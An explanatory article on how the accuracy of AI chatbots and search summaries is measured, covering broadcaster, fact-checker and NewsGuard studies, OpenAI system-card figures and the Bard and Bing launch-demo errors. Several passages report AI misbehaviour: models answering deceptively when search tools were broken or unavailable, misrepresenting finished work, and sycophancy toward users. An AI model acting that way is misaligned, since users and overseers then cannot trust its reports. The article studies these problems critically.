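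If the parent whose child bumped their head had opened the links, they would have found no instruction to keep the child awake. Checking links helps less when the page is wrong, and it reveals omissions only if the person reads well beyond the sentence the overview used. Omissions were the main weakness of the health overviews, so checking each sentence against its link would miss most of what the physicians found lacking.

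For health questions, the ordinary results below the overview are a better second source than its links. More than half of the top five results in Agnoli and colleagues' study were pages the overview hadn't cited, so they provide separate evidence. The top results also came more often from the Cleveland Clinic (8.0% of results, compared with 4.7% of the overviews' citations) and Britain's National Health Service (3.1% compared with 1.5%).

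A reader's check also applies only to the version of the overview they checked. Xu and colleagues compared overviews that Google showed for the same query on different days and found identical text in 0.06% of the pairs and identical sets of links in 0.24%.

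## Reviews by journalists and fact-checkers

A journalist who knows the story can notice faults that nobody anticipated, whereas criteria like the ones physicians wrote for health answers catch an omission only if somebody thought of it in advance. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini replied that he allegedly had, and cited as evidence a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France segment. Software comparing the answer with a transcript would have found nearly the same words in both, but the broadcaster's reviewer recognized that Gemini had treated a joke as reporting.

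*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025, includes errors that take some knowledge of the subject to spot. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that he had already escalated one, presenting a judgment as fact and without attribution.

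### The EBU and BBC study

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a slant that isn't in the cited source). For each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know. The main results cover 2,709 answers.

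Reviewers in each country could catch errors that come from relying on foreign sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots using news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were still mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found significant sourcing issues in 31%, significant accuracy issues in 20% and a significant lack of context in 14%, and many answers had more than one of these problems. Gemini had at least one significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

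Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly, 12% had significant issues with the accuracy of the quotes. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included two quotes that reviewers couldn't find anywhere, one attributed to the Unite union and the other to the city council. It also altered a third quote.

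The BBC had run a similar test of the same four assistants six months earlier, so the EBU could compare the BBC's results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The drop is too large to put down to chance, and it happened even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

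The EBU said in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It doesn't appear to have published another round by early December 2026. The existing results are therefore for old versions of the products, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Why 45% is not the share of false answers

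The press release's full title says that AI assistants misrepresent news content "45% of the time". *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (Bersin, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the answers were wrong. Neither description matches what the journalists counted, because the 45% could include an answer that had every fact right but no links.

The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers, including the 20% that had a significant accuracy issue. The other 25% of answers, more than half of those with a significant issue, had no significant accuracy issue. The journalists' complaints about these concerned sourcing, context or the way the answer presented opinions.

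Gemini was about as accurate as the other three assistants; all four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers. But Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Excluding Gemini would lower the overall figure from 45% to 34%.

The broadcasters' wording may have increased the number of sourcing faults. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle). Such a request gives the assistant one more way to fail, and few users make one.

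The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome. In their report, they ask for more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and the reviewers were often judging how an assistant had treated their own organization's work. They applied a newsroom's standards, which are stricter than most readers'. For example, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. The police had reopened it while his appeal was still underway. A BBC reviewer called the error materially unfair to the police and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint, though many readers would think it minor.

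The 20% figure is closer to a rate of false answers, but it's probably too low. It leaves out answers with only minor errors, which the journalists rated as having "some issues". Some unsourced claims may also be false without the reviewer being able to tell.

The choice of questions affected the results at least as much as the choice of assistant did. The EBU lists the six questions that most often led to significant issues and the six that least often did, excluding sourcing problems. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" led to such issues in 48% of answers, and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" in 47%. A question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup did so in only 9%. The rate averaged about 44% for the six hardest questions and 15% for the six easiest. A study that used only one of these groups would have reached a very different conclusion about the same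 products.

In a study from May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The results show the same gap between a broad count of faults and a narrow one. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Even the lower rate is high for questions about elections.

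### Answers that change from day to day

The EBU's broadcasters collected their answers within a few weeks, while Full Fact tested leading chatbots daily for ten weeks to see whether they would repeat a good answer from one day to the next. Its 22 questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers compared the chatbots' answers with their own and scored them by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

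*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. In a handful of cases they gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one chatbot stopped answering coherently. Inconsistency is a problem for users because they normally ask once and see only that day's answer.

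It's also a problem for anyone who tests a chatbot on a single day. Suppose a chatbot has an independent 80% chance of getting each of 22 questions right each day. On about 97% of days, it would get between 14 and 21 right, so its measured accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Over a week, it would get about 17 of the 22 questions wrong at least once, although on any one day it would typically get only four or five wrong.

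A single correct answer is weak evidence that a chatbot will answer that question reliably. If it gets a question wrong one time in five, the chance that n answers are all correct is 0.8^n, so a tester would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. This example is extreme because it assumes every question is equally unstable. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a few cases, so most real errors are probably more stable.

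Random variation affects large studies less. The EBU has about 90 answers to each of its shared questions, so lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. But they don't cancel out if something changes all the answers together, such as a new version of the model. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and rates news sites for reliability, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that answers can also vary with a user's location, subscription and earlier conversations, and with new reporting on the subject.

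New reporting doesn't always correct chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published articles about them, and several chatbots gave misinformation both times.

Companies can also correct the specific answers a tester complains about. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR showed Microsoft the queries that its search engine, Bing, had failed on, and those queries no longer bring up an AI summary. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Repeating the test with the same questions would now give better results, but it wouldn't show whether the products had improved on other questions.

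Users can do a little of this testing themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources again, and that the second answer is usually better. A second try may correct an error caused by chance or a hasty search, but it's less likely to help when the chatbot finds the same outdated page both times.

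### Identifying an article from an excerpt

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test with a much narrower task, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied one excerpt from each article. They gave the 200 excerpts to eight AI search products and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The products got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong.

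This test measures how well chatbots find and name a source, so its error rate can't be applied to answers in general. A chatbot that can't tell where a paragraph came from may still answer a question about the news correctly. Some of the publishers also block the AI companies' crawlers, so the product may not have had permission to read the article. In that case it should have declined to answer. The products seldom declined, so the result is partly a measure of guessing. ChatGPT answered all 200 queries and got 57% completely wrong and 28% completely right.

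People were still using these figures more than a year later as evidence about other tasks. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), published in May, repeats the failure rates of 57% for ChatGPT and 37% for Perplexity, the lowest of the eight. It acknowledges that the numbers are over a year old but adds that they "have not improved", citing the Forum AI study as confirmation. That study asked different questions and scored the answers differently, so it can't show whether the products have become better at identifying articles. The Tow Center's test included Grok-2 and a beta version of Grok-3, both now far out of date, and would have to be repeated to show how much has changed.

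Critics also often object that such tests don't show how well people would have done without AI. This objection is weaker for the Tow Center's test, which used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. Somebody with a search engine could therefore have found nearly all of the articles, and the AI products did badly by comparison. But the task favored conventional search engines, because matching an exact string of words is what they do best. AI search products often rewrite the query first, which may lose the exact wording.

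### Tests built on known falsehoods

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. For these tests, NewsGuard chooses false claims that are spreading online, usually ten, and writes three prompts for each. The "innocent" prompt asks whether the claim is true. The "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks how or why it happened. The "malign" prompt asks the chatbot to write something, such as a script, that presents the claim as true.

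The June 2025 edition, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, gives the full counts. Of 330 responses from 11 chatbots, 94 repeated the false claim, 38 declined to answer and 198 debunked the claim. A month later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the results were much better. The table adds the two August tests, for which the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two:

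| Test | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The headline about false information nearly doubling is correct, but the chatbots also debunked more claims in August 2025 than a year earlier. Both figures could rise because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among answered prompts, the share that repeated a falsehood rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. NewsGuard describes the change as a tradeoff.

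The rate also fell from 28% to 20% and then rose to 35% within two months, which is hard to explain by changes in the chatbots alone. Each edition has only ten claims, so one unusually convincing claim can add up to ten percentage points to the rate. In June 2025, six of the 11 chatbots repeated a claim that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* had reported a version of the story, so even a careful reader might have believed it.

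The results for individual chatbots are based on very few answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives false-answer rates for August 2025 of 57% for Inflection, 47% for Perplexity and 17% for Gemini, up from 7% a year earlier. If each chatbot received 30 prompts, as in June, Gemini went from two false answers to five. Inflection would have given 17 false answers, and the gap between it and Gemini is much more convincing than Gemini's increase.

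NewsGuard's latest announced overall rate is from January 2026. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims again in May, but the announcement gives no overall rate.

These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot misleads people who ask it about the news, because NewsGuard picks only subjects on which a false story is circulating, often before reliable reporting is available. Two of its three types of prompt also push the chatbot toward the false answer. People who send malign prompts already know what they want the chatbot to write, so a false response doesn't deceive them, although it may help them deceive others.

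The mix of prompts can greatly change an audit's result. An audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, found an error rate of about 10% on neutral prompts and much worse results on adversarial ones, according to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*. A hypothetical chatbot that repeated false claims in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading ones and 50% of malign ones would average about 28% if tested on equal numbers of each, but a person who asked it whether a story was true would get a false answer 10% of the time.

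NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use them to write false stories. That is a good reason to test both, but a less convincing one for averaging the three types of prompt with equal weight, since nobody outside the companies knows how often users send each type. Publishing the three rates separately would let readers use the one that applies to them.

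### Ordinary search as a comparison

An error rate of one in four is hard to judge without knowing how accurate people's other sources of information are. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that researchers should compare AI tools with existing ways of searching, which were never perfectly neutral either. The EBU's journalists rated only AI assistants, so their study can't show whether someone using a search engine would have been better informed about the Myanmar earthquake.

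NPR's test with NewsGuard is one of the few that include this comparison. In mid-July 2026, the researchers turned 15 false narratives into 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, with no malign prompts. They put the questions to the six most popular chatbots in the US and to four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

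The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield said that a teacher whose students did that well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". When NPR compared the chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures to challenge the narrative. The chatbots failed less often than the ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above the results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the narratives, but Bing's summaries usually didn't.

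The standard for search results was lenient. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link passed, even though a reader might have clicked on a bad one. That makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive. But the standard for chatbots was lenient too, because a challenge anywhere in the answer was enough to avoid a complete failure. Meta AI wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the magazine *Le Point*, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped, that it had found no official confirmation. NPR classed such mixed answers as "muddled" and didn't count them among the three-quarters that debunked the claim.

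The comparison also covers only 15 narratives, all of them foreign propaganda and in English. Chatbots may have a particular advantage with propaganda because they can compare sources and comment on their credibility, while readers of a list of links have to do this themselves. For a question such as who the pope is, an ordinary results page might well do better than the chatbots did in 2025. Google's spokesperson objected that NPR's queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is probably true, but, as with SimpleQA, only Google has the data to show how much it matters.

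## What companies measure on their own users' conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can test it on the questions its users ask, which outside researchers rarely see. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. With web browsing on, 4.5% of the factual claims in its best model's answers were wrong. That figure approximates a production rate, which is the error rate on the questions people ask the released product.

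### What a production rate requires

A sound estimate starts with a random sample of real queries. Xu and colleagues used real queries, but only trending ones. Even a company's own sample can have gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safety, describes how the company samples ChatGPT conversations for some of its safety forecasts. The sample excludes conversations with images and those of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well ask different questions, for example about confidential work.

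The test also has to use the configuration people get, including the model version, instructions, search tool and amount of reasoning. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update of ChatGPT, explains that the company ran its safety tests at the lowest settings because those cover the vast majority of usage.

Someone then has to check the grader, because when errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the measured error rate. If 2% of claims are false and the grader catches them all but also rejects 2% of the true ones, the measured error rate will be about 4%.

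Finally, the estimate needs weights. If a product uses several models, or people ask several kinds of questions, the overall rate is

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where each e is the error rate for one model or kind of question and each w is its share of use. A company that publishes the error rates without the shares leaves the reader unable to work out the total.

### The GPT-5 figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". A model grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. GPT-5 was really several models: a fast one called "main", a slower one called "thinking", and a router that chose between them. OpenAI compared these two with the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3:

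| With browsing on | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These are large improvements, but the table doesn't give an error rate for ChatGPT as a whole, because OpenAI did not publish how often the router chose each model. Overall, 10.9% of answers would have had a major error if main wrote 90% of them, and 8.2% if the two models wrote half each. The table also omits the smaller "mini" versions that users got after reaching their usage limit.

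The 4.8% also leaves out answers with only minor errors. GPT-5 thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, of which about 0.34 were false. If no answer had more than one false claim, about 34% of answers would contain one. The share of answers with any false claim is therefore between 4.8% and 34%, depending on how many of the false claims fall in the same answers.

GPT-5 main made about 38% fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, partly because its answers contained fewer claims overall. The share of claims that were wrong fell by 26%. Users also got nearly one fewer correct claim per answer, which may be worthwhile if it means fewer errors.

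The check on the grader is the weakest part of the test. People who assessed the same claims agreed with it only 75% of the time. If they had found errors in fewer than a quarter of those claims, a grader that accepted every claim would have agreed with them more often. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the claims, so the sample may have included unusually many doubtful ones. Its staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. This is plausible, because checking claims is tedious and the grader could search the web for each one, but it makes the absolute percentages depend on OpenAI's judgment of who was right. The comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same grader assessed all four and would have to be biased toward the newer ones to produce such large differences.

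The same card has two other error rates for GPT-5 thinking. On LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, about 1% or less of the model's claims were wrong with browsing on. On SimpleQA without web access, it got 40% of the questions wrong. A journalist could accurately report an error rate of about 1%, 4.5% or 40% for the same model, depending on which measurement they cited.

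Real prompts produced more errors than LongFact and FActScore did. A biography of a notable person is a fairly easy task for a model that can search, while users ask about their own tax situation or a product that came out last week. Users' questions are surely easier than SimpleQA's, but critics of benchmarks often assume they are easier than test questions in general. The gap may be partly an artifact of using different graders, since OpenAI graded the public prompts with o3, which could mark a claim "unsure".

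### What happens without browsing

*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post on the model OpenAI released that December, cites figures that Mashable took from the company's documentation. The average hallucination rate was 16.8% for GPT-5 thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 thinking. GPT-5.2's rate was lower with browsing on. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many developers who build on OpenAI's models don't use browsing.

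Aigazine, an AI news site, gives a second set of figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. At least one major error appeared in 7.3% of answers from GPT-5 thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 and 5.8% from GPT-5.2. These look like the same measurement with browsing on. If so, turning browsing off nearly doubled the rate for GPT-5.2 and more than doubled it for GPT-5 thinking. Turning search off had a larger effect in Braintrust's test on recent events, where it more than tripled GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate. The effect on users' prompts is probably smaller because many of them ask about things that a model can answer from memory.

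A search tool that fails can be worse than one that is switched off, because the model may answer as if it had worked. In 2025 OpenAI gave models browsing tasks with broken tools and classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5 thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the search tool is unavailable for a task that would normally require it. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra did.

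Aigazine's figures also make it hard to follow the production rate over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 thinking had errors in 4.5% of its claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. In December, the figures for GPT-5 thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. The error rate for claims fell by three-quarters while the rate of answers with major errors rose by half, which a change in the model's accuracy alone can't easily explain. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models within one card, but not across cards.

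The size of a reported improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 cut hallucinations by "roughly 30 to 40 percent". Answers with a major error were 34% less common than with GPT-5.1, but only 21% less common than with GPT-5, which had done better than GPT-5.1.

### The move to harder prompts

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was reporting something different. The July card for GPT-5.6 tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. The August card uses three sets of prompts:

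- "factuality-heavy" prompts, which are representative of the ChatGPT conversations that depend most on facts
- conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI writes that it chose these prompts to provide "a sensitive research signal over time" and that the resulting error rates "do not reflect production prevalence". GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

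The update gave Sol to Plus and Pro subscribers, while free and Go users got a different default model, evidently Luna. For most ChatGPT users, the improvement on factual questions was therefore probably closer to 30% than to 60%.

In September the GPT-6 Astra card went back to a single test, the flagged conversations. OpenAI writes that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, and that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also did substantially better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also list only this test under hallucinations.

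### What a relative reduction hides

A 60% reduction could mean a drop from 50% to 20% or from 1% to 0.4%. The first would change how people should use the product, but most users would never notice the second. OpenAI charts the rates behind its August figures, but those rates apply only to the selected prompts.

The reduction on hard prompts also doesn't determine the reduction for users. Suppose that 2% of the answers people get are to hard prompts, that the share of those answers with an error falls from 50% to 20%, and that the other 98% of answers have an error 5% of the time, with no improvement. The overall rate before the update is

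0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.9%

and afterward it is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.3%

The company could truthfully announce 60% fewer errors on hard prompts, although users would see only 10% fewer. If the easy answers had also improved by 60%, the overall error rate would have fallen to about 2.4%. The second case is probably closer to what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it improved about as much on the factuality-heavy prompts, which are much more ordinary than the other two sets. But a reader still can't tell whether the error rate started at 5.9% or 15%.

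Users can't work out how many errors are left by combining several announcements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that catalogs claims and their sources, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. If the later tests used the same prompts and grader, GPT-5.6 Sol would have about a fifth of GPT-5.3 Instant's error rate on the high-stakes prompts and about a quarter on the flagged conversations.

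OpenAI gives both relative and absolute numbers when the news is bad. In July, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, and explained that this was a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, so "the absolute rate remains low". That's a fair point, and readers also need the absolute rates to judge a 60% drop in factual errors.

### Errors that users have already noticed

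Flagged conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but on unrelated questions. If a tester collects only questions that the older model got wrong, and that model repeats its mistakes, it will fail all of them and the newer model will fail 10%. The newer model will appear to make 90% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. The effect is smaller in practice because real models share many of their mistakes. Its size also depends on whether the flagged conversations came from the model used as the baseline, and OpenAI says only that they came from users of its prior models.

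The July results fit this worry. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the errors users had flagged significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it made only slightly fewer errors in total. It seems to have replaced some old errors with new ones. To OpenAI's credit, the card reports both measures.

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum and got the wrong answer, 1987, would have had no reason to complain. Flagged conversations therefore overrepresent errors that look wrong or soon cause trouble, and a model could make fewer of those without making fewer of the errors that nobody catches.

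### Whether the hard tests are worth the loss

The best argument for hard prompts is that they make progress easier to detect. Suppose a new model reduces the share of answers with errors by a fifth. If that share falls from 50% to 40%, a tester needs just under 400 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it falls from 5% to 4%, the tester needs about 6,700. Grader mistakes also distort results more when errors are rare, since correct answers marked wrong can outnumber real errors. And an average over all conversations could hide a dangerous weakness on medical questions if few people ask them.

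These are good reasons to run hard tests, but not to stop publishing a production rate alongside them. A few thousand more answers is a small number for OpenAI, which replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks to look for misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra. Grading facts with web searches costs more than that kind of check, but OpenAI can probably afford it. The grader's mistakes are harder to handle, but people could review a sample of its grades, and OpenAI could publish a range instead of a single figure.

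OpenAI can already estimate how often problems will occur in real use before it releases a model. Its method, called deployment simulation, takes a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write another. Software then labels the new replies. The July card uses this method to forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real replies, the typical forecast of disallowed content was off by a factor of 1.2. For misaligned behavior, such as hiding uncertainty or misrepresenting finished work, the factor was 1.5. If factual errors were as predictable as misaligned behavior, a forecast of 5% would mean a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%. That would be far more informative to users than "60% lower".

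One of the behaviors in the simulation is "fabricated facts", and OpenAI writes that the overall rate is "very low". ChatGPT could still often state false things, because OpenAI identifies these behaviors by examining the model's reasoning, which would tend to miss an honest mistake such as relying on an outdated news story about NATO. OpenAI also says that its grader is less precise for this category.

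After a release, a company can grade a random sample of real replies instead of simulating conversations. OpenAI did this in 2025 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. GPT-5 main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's on a fixed set of test conversations. OpenAI reported that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early live trials, so the fixed test was a fairly good predictor of the change for real users.

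Results on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to what users experience. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had made difficult on purpose, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its live experiments. It planned to investigate the discrepancy. For factual errors, the public has no live figure to compare with results on difficult prompts.

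### Google's 28% and Anthropic's benchmarks

Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* mentions a Google internal test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. The figure is probably the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly, although "internal test" suggests that Google checked its answers to real searches and kept the result quiet. If the figure does come from SimpleQA Verified, it measures what the model knows without searching, not how well the search product works.

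Google claims that AI Overviews do better than the model alone. Oumi measured a 9% error rate for overviews using Gemini 3, about a third of the model's 28%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions overlap but aren't identical. Still, the difference is consistent with Google's claim and too large to dismiss.

The results that *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview also come from test questions. The model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic also tested models in 12 languages with questions from ECLeKTic, a Google dataset based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview had the lowest share of wrong answers among the models compared, at 12.1%. These scores are useful for comparing what models know, but a headline saying Claude is "wrong 30% of the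 time" would be as misleading as the one about Gemini.

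## False statements in launch demonstrations

Many more people see a company's launch demonstration than read its system card. A demonstration is an output, video or live session that a company presents to show what its product does. Between February 2023 and August 2025, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each presented at least one demonstration containing a false or harmful statement, which outsiders then pointed out.

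### Google's Bard on the James Webb telescope

Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on February 6, 2023. An animation it posted on Twitter showed a user asking which new discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Two of Bard's three answers, about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies 13 billion years old, were correct, according to the Space.com article *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*. The third, that Webb had taken "the very first pictures" of a planet beyond the solar system, was false.

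The James Webb Space Telescope launched in 2021, but the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system, dates from 2004. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) explains that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the picture and that astronomers confirmed a year later that the object was a planet.

Astronomers noticed the mistake within two days. The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) quotes Bruce Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, who had photographed an exoplanet long before Webb's launch. He suggested that Google find a better example. Martin Coulter of Reuters reported the error on February 8, the day Google held a launch event for Bard in Paris. By then the advertisement had more than 880,000 views.

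Google replied that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which it was starting that week with a group of outside testers. So Google advertised Bard's answers before those testers had tried the chatbot.

The error probably came from misreading a NASA post from September 2022, which Nguyen points to in *Whoops*, a Business Insider article. NASA (2022) wrote that "for the first time" astronomers had used Webb to take a direct image of an exoplanet. The headline made clear that this was a first for Webb, but the sentence is easy to misread as a first for astronomy. The rest of the post explains that astronomers had already taken images of the same planet from the ground, and that the Hubble Space Telescope had photographed exoplanets before.

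Google did not publish what Bard based its answer on, so this explanation is a guess. Bard could have retrieved the post and misinterpreted it, or it could have learned the mistake from its training text, if other writers had already misreported the news there.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8. Bove reports that its shares fell by nearly 8%, from $108 to around $99. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) puts the largest drop during the day at 9%. Headlines blamed one false sentence about a telescope, but Google also held its Paris event that day, and Microsoft had presented an AI version of its search engine, Bing, the day before. Microsoft's shares rose 3%. Investors may have been reacting mostly to the prospect of Google losing searches to Microsoft, and have taken the error as a sign that Google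 was behind. The share price alone doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the error and how much to the competition from Microsoft.

### Microsoft's Bing on Gap and Lululemon

Microsoft's demonstration, on February 7, had more errors than Google's, but they attracted attention only after nearly a week. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who presented it, told the audience that the searches were real but that Microsoft had recorded them the day before, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* (2023). The requests included the key points of the clothing company Gap's latest quarterly results and a comparison with Lululemon, which makes sportswear.

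Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, compared the answers with the companies' reports and listed the differences in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted*, a dkb.blog post of February 13, 2023. He hadn't set out to look for errors, according to South West Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*. Other researchers also found mistakes in the demonstration.

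The table compares Bing's main figures with those in Gap Inc. (2022) and lululemon (2022), the companies' earnings announcements. "Adjusted" figures leave out unusual items, which for Gap were mainly a write-down of its Yeezy Gap clothing line and a gain from selling a distribution center.

| | Bing | Company announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | The same |
| Gap: adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
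| Gap: fall in merchandise margin | 3.7 points | 3.7 points adjusted, 4.8 before adjustment |
| Gap: adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Gap: adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Gap: sales forecast for the full year | Growth in the low double digits | None, but fourth-quarter sales could fall by mid-single digits |
| Lululemon: gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
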